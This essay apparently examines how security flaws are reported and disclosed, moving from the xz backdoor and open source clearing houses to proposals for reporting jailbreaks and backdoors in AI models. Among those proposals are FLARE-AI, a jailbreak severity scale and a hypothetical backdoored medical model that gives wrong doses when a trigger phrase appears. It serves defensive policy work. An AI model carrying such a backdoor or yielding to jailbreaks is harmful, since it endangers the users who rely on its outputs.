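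Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz after noticing that logging in to a test system took half a second longer than it should. According to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), Freund at first blamed Debian's version of xz and sent a preliminary report about that, then traced the problem to xz itself and told the distributors on the linux-distros list. One of them told CISA, and Red Hat assigned a CVE number. Freund didn't report the backdoor to the xz project because one of its maintainers seemed to be involved.

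Reporting the backdoor to the project, the usual first step, would have warned the attacker. Since November 2022, the project's address for bug reports had forwarded mail to both Collin and Jia Tan. Jia Tan had also arranged to receive the results of a Google service that automatically tests open source programs for bugs. When the backdoor began causing errors on Red Hat's systems in early March 2024, Jia Tan published a misleading explanation and then a revised backdoor within five days. Freund thought it possible that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but even then the attacker might have read the report.

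The distributors kept the backdoor secret for one day. Solar Designer (2024), who had suggested the delay, explained that it let several distributors replace the bad version and prepare advisories, so that their users could install an update when the news came out. Nobody knew how the attacker would react, and it seemed better to reduce the number of compromised systems before the announcement. CERT/CC and CISA were also making their own plans.

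Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, would have preferred to discuss the backdoor in public immediately. Freund replied that he would have hesitated to tell the list at all without a short period for distributors to prepare. I think one day was about right, because distributors only had to go back to an older version of xz, and Debian did so on the day it heard. Most of the affected systems were also test or frequently updated editions. CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident response centre, lists Debian's testing and unstable editions, Kali Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed among them.

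In the same discussion, Allbery and Marc Deslauriers of Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, disagreed about who benefits from delay. Allbery (2024) suggested that large companies with good security teams may prefer early publication because they can protect themselves before an update exists, which smaller organisations often can't do. Deslauriers answered that the large companies he dealt with wanted longer embargoes with advance warning for themselves, which Canonical had been resisting.

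### What a foundation could have changed

The Alibaba engineer's email went to Apache's central security team as well as to the committee in charge of Log4j. If a Log4j maintainer had been the attacker, the engineer could have written to the central team alone. The xz project had nobody above its maintainers, so Freund had to go to the distributors.

A foundation can also impose rules on its maintainers. Apache requires at least three members of a project's committee to approve a release, so Jia Tan couldn't have issued one alone under that rule. But three honest reviewers could still have missed the backdoor. Jia Tan hid most of it in files that looked like test data and put the script that activated it only in the release package, where it didn't stand out because such packages routinely contain extra scripts. An attacker who worked for more than two years to gain Collin's trust might also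 have joined the committee.

The advantage would have been clearer after the discovery, because a foundation can remove a maintainer and keep the project running. GitHub suspended the accounts of both maintainers, Collin and Jia Tan, but Collin still controlled the project's original website. Posting as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, he records that he stopped the mail to Jia Tan on 30 March, got his GitHub account back on 2 April and published clean releases on 29 May, two months after Freund's discovery. If Jia Tan had also controlled the website, the real project would have had no obvious place to continue.

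Even a large project's reporting address may depend on a few people. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, announced in July 2026 that Michael Catanzaro would step down in November after six years of handling its security reports, and that it needed a replacement. In the same announcement, quoted in Obenour (2026), GNOME shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 because most maintainers who fix a flaw during an embargo do so in the first month.

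A foundation doesn't control the copies of its software that other people run. Apache issued four versions of Log4j in December 2021, but it couldn't install them on other companies' servers. A foundation can still tell people when to stop relying on a program. When volunteers abandon a project, Apache moves it to the Apache Attic, where users can see that nobody maintains it.

### Which foundations hold AI projects

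Most of the relevant foundations belong to the Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, and vLLM, an inference engine. LF AI & Data hosts ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, and in 2023 it accepted RWKV, a family of open-weight language models. The Agentic AI Foundation, created in December 2025, looks after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF (2026)) has initiatives on AI security and vulnerability disclosure, but mainly writes guidance and tools for other projects.

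These foundations can take reports about code, such as a bug in vLLM, through their projects. It is much less clear whether any of them would take a report about a jailbreak or a backdoor in a model's weights. The security policies of PyTorch and llama.cpp advise people to run untrusted models in isolation, but that advice doesn't give someone who finds a malicious model anyone to report it to.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA introduced in July 2026, comes closer. An NVIDIA security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that it covers models as well as the permissions, guardrails and logs around them. The Alliance and the Linux Foundation have proposed guidelines for sharing what companies learn from security incidents involving AI agents. But Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, said he was still waiting for NVIDIA and the head of the Linux Foundation to work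 out the Alliance's purpose.

A foundation that did accept reports about weights would have authority over few of the models people use. OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek publish their own weights and decide what to do about reports. If one of them gave an older model to a foundation, the foundation could do several things that were missing in the cases above:

- Keep a reporting address open after the company loses interest or closes.
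- Require two people to approve new weights, and sign the chat template.
- Leave a notice like those in Apache's Attic when it withdraws a model, which Runway didn't do for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For now, though, foundations can probably do more through the software they already host. The PyTorch Foundation doesn't own Llama, but it hosts vLLM, whose maintainers could add the warning about altered templates that LM Studio lacked.

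### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The European Union is turning some of what Apache does into a legal duty. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, but it has a lighter set for an "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal entity, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to give sustained support to particular open source products intended for commercial use, and that keeps them viable. Apache fits this description well, but xz would have had no steward, because Collin is an individual.

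A steward must write a security policy that encourages developers to build secure software, handle vulnerabilities properly and report them voluntarily. It must cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market. It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the product. It must also report serious incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act.

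The reporting rules have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Stewards' duties start on 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act.

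If these rules had applied to Apache in 2021, it wouldn't have had to report the flaw when the engineer emailed on 24 November, because nobody was known to be exploiting it. The reports of attacks on 9 December would have required Apache to send a warning by the next day. By then the news was public, so the warning would have added little. The duty to have a policy could have helped more if it had led Apache to decide in advance how to publish an urgent fix. The EU rule also gives governments less secret information than the Chinese one, which also covers flaws that attackers aren't yet using.

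It is doubtful whether the Act covers published weights, because it defines software as computer code and a weights file consists almost entirely of numbers. A company that sells a chatbot application in the EU is responsible for the whole product, including the model, so it could have to deal with a flaw in the model. Some AI systems evidently count as products too, because the Act explains how they can comply with both it and the EU AI Act. A model posted free of charge is different, because the Act doesn't cover software that nobody supplies commercially. Its preamble also says that merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market, so most model hubs could argue that they have no duties under the Act.

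A foundation that looked after a model might not count as a steward either, because the Act's definition of open source requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute the product. Llama's licence restricts some uses, and it isn't clear what a trained model's source code would be. Regulators could settle this by saying that weights count as software, but until they do, the Act may not provide a reporting channel for open models.

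### Who gets the fix first

While foundations prepared for these duties, several companies began to offer their members fixes for open source software before anyone else received them. The flood of AI-assisted reports that hit the kernel's security team had reached other projects too. OpenSSL's developers told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that messages to their security address had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. The new schemes, called clearing houses, collect reports in private, remove duplicates and arrange fixes. The ones below all date from May or June 2026.

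| Scheme | Run by | Who receives fixes | What members contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Subscribers, with one service initially only for founding partners in finance | A subscription |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | Coalition members and Chainguard's customers, before public disclosure | Findings from members, fees from customers |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | The maintainers of the affected project, who review them for public release | Fees in three tiers and one to ten engineers |
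| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's group for finance | Member banks at first, through a private repository | Shared funding for fixes |

The main criticism comes from Karan Saini of OpenUK, which represents Britain's open source industry. Saini writes in *Security and Vendor response* that companies are now repairing a public resource first for the organisations that can pay. Red Hat promises to offer its fixes to the original projects, but Saini thinks it is too early to know whether such promises will be enough. No vendor publishes how long members have a fix before the public does, or what share of findings ever leads to a fix in the original project. Both figures would help to show whether the promises are enough.

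The figures that vendors do publish are less useful. Chainguard said at Athena's launch that it had processed more than 20,000 findings and shipped over 2,000 patches. Three weeks later it said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. Some findings are duplicates, and one patch can fix several flaws, so these totals don't show how many flaws remain or how many repairs have reached the public.

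A respectable argument for early access is that attackers can study a published patch and have a working exploit within hours, endangering anyone who hasn't yet installed the update. Hospitals, banks and phone networks, which many people depend on, may need several days to test it. Akrites promises in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* to measure its success by how many systems receive a patch, not by when the patch comes out. Saini concedes that the reasoning "is not obviously wrong".

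Payment can also be defended. Obenour points out that companies want a contract that guarantees a fix by a certain time. A volunteer may refuse such a contract even for good money, because it requires someone to be available at all hours, which takes a team. Chainguard's *Follow the money* says of the company's pricing that "everyone who makes the world safer rides free" and that those who create work pay. This is a seller's account of its customers, but the work is real, and it is hard to see who else would fund it on this scale. IBM has also offered one of Lightwell's two services free to more than 185 universities and 100 nonprofits.

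The secrecy is harder to defend than the price. Akrites itself warns that each additional party that knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely, and that includes every customer who can study a private fix. Meanwhile, people who aren't customers have no update. Linux distributors have long received private warnings too, but the linux-distros mailing list charges no fee and sets a firm deadline for publication. Athena lets whoever submits a finding choose how long to keep it secret.

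Some maintainers are moving the other way, which gives little support to a long private period. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) welcomes a decision by the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, to take reports of low and medium severity in public. libxml2's maintainer rejected embargoes altogether in 2025, according to Brockmeier (2025), who notes that far more organisations use such projects than help to sustain them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy also thinks AI has made embargoes less effective and wants projects to patch and release faster.

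Akrites is the easiest of the four schemes to reconcile with these projects, because it follows each project's own rules on embargoes. Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, requires those who report a flaw to supply a patch, so maintainers don't have to start from nothing. Akrites has also promised to be the "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody looks after. That would have been useful to Collin in 2022, if Akrites had helped him without taking over. The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* asks whether the scheme can support maintainers without displacing them. Members also influence which reports Akrites handles first, so a flaw that matters mainly to non-members may wait.

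How well Akrites will work remains to be seen. It was due to begin accepting reports in September, according to Poireault (2026), *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. It had already received thousands, about 30 per cent of them duplicates, by Robinson's estimate. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that announcing such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure on a large scale, and that the public record of disclosures would show whether it had succeeded.

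The same dispute already applies to models, since 0DIN sells early warnings of jailbreaks and keeps most of its reports hidden from everyone else. Early access is somewhat safer with models, because a hosting company can add a filter without sending its customers a file to compare with an older one. However, a small organisation that runs Llama itself is less likely to pay for the warning. A fixed publication date would matter more to that organisation than a lower price, because without a date it might never hear about the jailbreak.

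## Proposals for a reporting centre for AI flaws

Akrites and the other clearing houses collect reports of flaws in open source software. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model still has to work out whom to tell, and between 2024 and 2026 researchers made four proposals to change that. The earliest is mainly a set of rules for judging reports, while the latest is for an organisation that would grade reports, run embargoes and pay finders.

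### Judging a model by its own description

People expect AI models to make mistakes, so not every bad answer is worth reporting. A spam filter's developer learns very little from one spam email that gets through, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is a real problem. The same behaviour can be a failure in one model and normal in another. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) therefore propose judging each model against its model card, the document in which its developer describes it.

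The card would state the model's intent, meaning what it is for and how well it should work. A malware detector's card might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. The card would also state the model's scope, mainly to exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope. A report would go through these steps:

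1. The finder submits inputs, along with outputs that the model shouldn't have produced, and argues that they contradict the card. A single example is enough.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the claim and decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can reject the report if the examples are unrepresentative.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer.
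4. An accepted flaw goes on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. The examples stay on file for automatic retesting of later versions.

Cattell and colleagues organised a trial of this process at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. The developers in the trial had agreed to answer reports about models with detailed cards. Most people who post a derivative model will not do that much.

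Developers also write their own cards, so they can set a low standard. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Mistral's base model, which other people are supposed to adapt and build into larger systems. Its card is sparse, and a developer can exclude most reports by stating that a model has no protections. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, under which reports about a purpose would count once enough people used the model for it, even if the developer never mentioned that purpose. This would suit open models, but somebody would have to count the uses, and a developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

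### A centre that passes reports on

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors including Longpre and Appel, proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would receive reports in a standard format and send them to everyone who could help. Besides the model's developer, that could include data providers, model hubs, hosting companies, application makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaws later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

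For open models, the list of recipients is the best part of the plan, because it includes the hubs and hosting companies that CERT/CC left out in VU#667211.

The centre would still need to know who is affected by each flaw. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe a system of subscriptions in which Meta might follow the tag "Llama 3.3" and a government agency might follow a tag for cybersecurity. A hosting company could follow every model it runs. But a report about a derivative model would reach Meta only if someone had recorded that the model came from Llama, and many uploaders don't record a model's origin.

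Longpre and Appel also want companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Without that promise, terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter people from testing. The promise matters less for a model that researchers can download and test on their own computers, although they may still worry about what they can legally publish.

### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

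Several of the same people then built a web form, FLARE-AI. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Recipients of reports said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC and Google ask reporters this.

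Someone reporting a flaw in an open model has fewer options. Four of the 12 reporting systems are run by companies that accept reports only about their own systems, and the OECD's is a framework without a public reporting form. Among the rest, CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE and 0DIN accept reports about any model and share them with others. Of these, only CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and none of the listed organisations is a Chinese developer, which is a serious gap for open models.

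FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the site stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise the finder fills in six to about 30 fields, depending on the earlier answers, and the site produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The site suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the finder decides who receives the report. The site doesn't have to keep a copy, because finders can download their reports and send them themselves.

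*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the reporting system launched on 1 July 2026 as a demo. The system delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.

One of FLARE-AI's connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security incidents review incoming reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. In August, Gleave still described FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on companies choosing to take part.

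According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to open its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and to require all reports meant for CISA to go there after 17 November. A finder who wants CISA to act can no longer rely on a report sent to VINCE, so FLARE-AI needs a separate connection to CISA.

Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. Their sample report identifies the affected system by name, version and web address, which is enough for a closed service. A report about a derivative model also needs the file's fingerprint and the name of the original model, because without them nobody can look for other copies.

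### What companies accept now

FLARE-AI can deliver a report to a company, but someone there must be willing to handle it. Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper described the main channels for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026.

| Company | Channel for jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic must accept the finder, who signs a secrecy agreement. Even fixed jailbreaks stay secret without its consent |
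| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks in its closed model Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no secrecy agreement and no payment. Finders can tell other companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI | Bounty for the same weapons | OpenAI must accept the finder. The secrecy agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for legal complaints | No promise to act, and nowhere to describe the method |
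| SpaceXAI | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | Not applicable |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's address to report a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

Secrecy agreements are reasonably meant to stop people from publishing a dangerous method before the company has blocked it, but that doesn't explain why they should last forever. Gleave proposes that they permanently cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected companies. Like the Linux kernel project's rule for flaws found with AI, this would let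 deployers of open models learn of a problem without giving attackers a working prompt.

Some companies pay well for reports of other flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). But OpenAI's reporting forms cover only its own systems, so anyone who finds a backdoor in a third party's derivative model is unlikely to receive a company's bounty.

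Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty for breaking safety filters before their public release. Developers of open models have the most reason to do the same, because they control every copy of a model only until they release it.

Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Gleave wants the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though private sharing would be hard for outsiders to see.

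### Grading a jailbreak

Companies also decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, and judgments can differ widely, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

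Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It had also asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review the government's report, which she did without pay. In an article quoted by Willison (2026), she called Fable 5's behaviour "the model working as intended" for defenders. Anthropic still added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time.

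Anthropic then began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from level 0 to level 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

| Score | Low if the jailbreak | High if the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere | Greatly speeds up the work of experts |
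| Breadth | Works on only one vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or remains secret with a trusted reporter | Is already public |

The total of the four scores gives a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4j flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

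Open models can greatly lower a jailbreak's grade under this rule. If a jailbreak gets a closed model to do something GLM-5.3 does for anyone who downloads it, the jailbreak adds little, so its grade should fall when GLM-5.3 comes out. A jailbreak of GLM-5.3 itself would also score close to zero, because attackers can simply train the refusals away. Both grades are reasonable measures of what an attacker gains, but the scale wouldn't measure the harm to a pharmacy whose chatbot issues refunds to anyone who uses the jailbreak. It also isn't designed for backdoors, which harm the model's own users.

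Graders can raise the level if no fix is likely soon. That would be true of most jailbreaks in weights that people have already downloaded, so the scale needs a clearer rule for open models.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Gleave doesn't think companies should grade reports without outside checks, since a serious jailbreak makes their safeguards look weak. The proposed solution is an independent clearing house, which would do four jobs:

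- Accept reports all year, after checking who the finder is.
- Grade them on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
- Tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with a limit.
- Help the finder publish afterwards, pay a bounty, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

The participating companies would fund the bounties. The identity checks would protect against people who join to collect other finders' methods, but they would rule out the anonymous reports that FLARE-AI allows.

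Two other projects have similar names or aims. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. Experts said the government had oversold it but it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The Linux Foundation has proposed SAFE, a platform for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Companies could use SAFE to learn what went wrong elsewhere, but arranging an embargo for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet is a different task.

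### One backdoor, four designs

Suppose a popular derivative of Alder's model, called MedNotes, summarises medical records. A researcher can show that it gives wrong doses whenever a certain phrase appears. The researcher writes to the uploader and gets no answer. The uploader may have planted the backdoor, copied it unknowingly from someone else's file, or stopped reading email.

| Design | Who receives the report | Who can act | Who publishes | Who pays |
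|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | The uploader, then possibly the panel | Nobody who receives it, except the uploader | The list, if the panel accepts the flaw | Undecided |
| Coordination centre | The centre, then Alder, the hub, hosting companies and makers of applications | The hub and the companies running MedNotes | The centre, after a delay | Undecided |
| FLARE-AI | Whoever the researcher selects, such as the hub, Alder and CERT/CC | The hub; CERT/CC can find and warn others | CERT/CC or the researcher | Each recipient pays its own staff |
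| Clearing house | The clearing house, then affected AI companies and government bodies | Alder, by warning users; the hub, if someone includes it | The researcher, with help | Participating companies |

Coordinated flaw disclosure works worst here because it depends on the uploader answering. Its process allows an appeal when a developer rejects a report, but has no step for a developer who never answers. The panel could treat a month without an answer as a rejection, but it would then have to judge MedNotes against a model card that the uploader may have left blank. Even so, an expert ruling would help a hub decide whether to delete a suspicious file.

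The proposed coordination centre would have the best list of recipients, but it doesn't exist. The closest alternative available today is FLARE-AI. If FLARE-AI doesn't suggest the hub hosting the model as a recipient, the finder can still download the report and send it there. CERT/CC can also publish without the uploader's consent, so an uploader who doesn't respond can't keep the backdoor secret indefinitely.

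The clearing house would suit a jailbreak that affects five closed services, because each company could fix its own. It would suit MedNotes less well, because the companies funding the bounties, apart from Alder, would have little reason to pay for a flaw in someone else's file, and Gleave doesn't list the hub as a recipient. Adding hubs and hosting companies to the list would be an easy improvement.

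None of the designs includes money for finding copies of MedNotes and testing them for the trigger, and LegalHelper would need the same checks. These could take far more work than the original report, and the hub or volunteers would have to do them.

### Objections to a central body

A collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals and spies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. That helps protect against a breach of the site, but each recipient keeps a copy of the report, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. They also plan to let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk in later versions, which seems to require storing them somewhere. Software also needs stored reports to detect duplicates, and security researchers warned that many near-identical reports could flood the system.

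A clearing house would have to store reports to grade them and run embargoes. Gleave also wants it to host shared data for training filters, and that data would probably include many working jailbreaks. Since the jailbreaks would keep working on open models, the clearing house should delete them when it no longer needs them and give recipients only what they need to build a defence.

Participation is voluntary in all four proposals, so companies could stay out. Gleave expects fear of lawsuits and regulation to bring them in, but says it can also keep them away, because a written record of a risk may later help someone who sues. A more convincing answer is that a centre can be useful without everyone's agreement. If it sets a publication date in advance, a company that ignores the report loses the chance to prepare, and a hub can remove a backdoored file without the uploader's cooperation.

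The hardest objection to answer is that a central body would have to decide what counts as harmful. Cattell and colleagues describe disputes over whether a model is politically biased, where two of a developer's stated aims may conflict. Judging the model against the developer's own model card avoids imposing one view on everyone, but it gives the developer much power over the result. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind and leaves the decision to the recipients. This keeps the form neutral, though its categories of harm still reflect choices that others may dispute.

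Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* takes a narrower approach. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of a security flaw if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. It handles most problems with a model's behaviour separately. A centre that began with security flaws that meet these conditions would have fewer arguments about values. The backdoor in MedNotes would qualify if deleting the file counts as a fix.

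The uploader of an uncensored derivative has removed the refusals on purpose and usually advertises the fact, so the model matches its card. Some people consider it dangerous and others want it for research or fiction. A reporting centre could record what the model can do and tell the hub, but the hub would still have to decide whether to keep hosting it.
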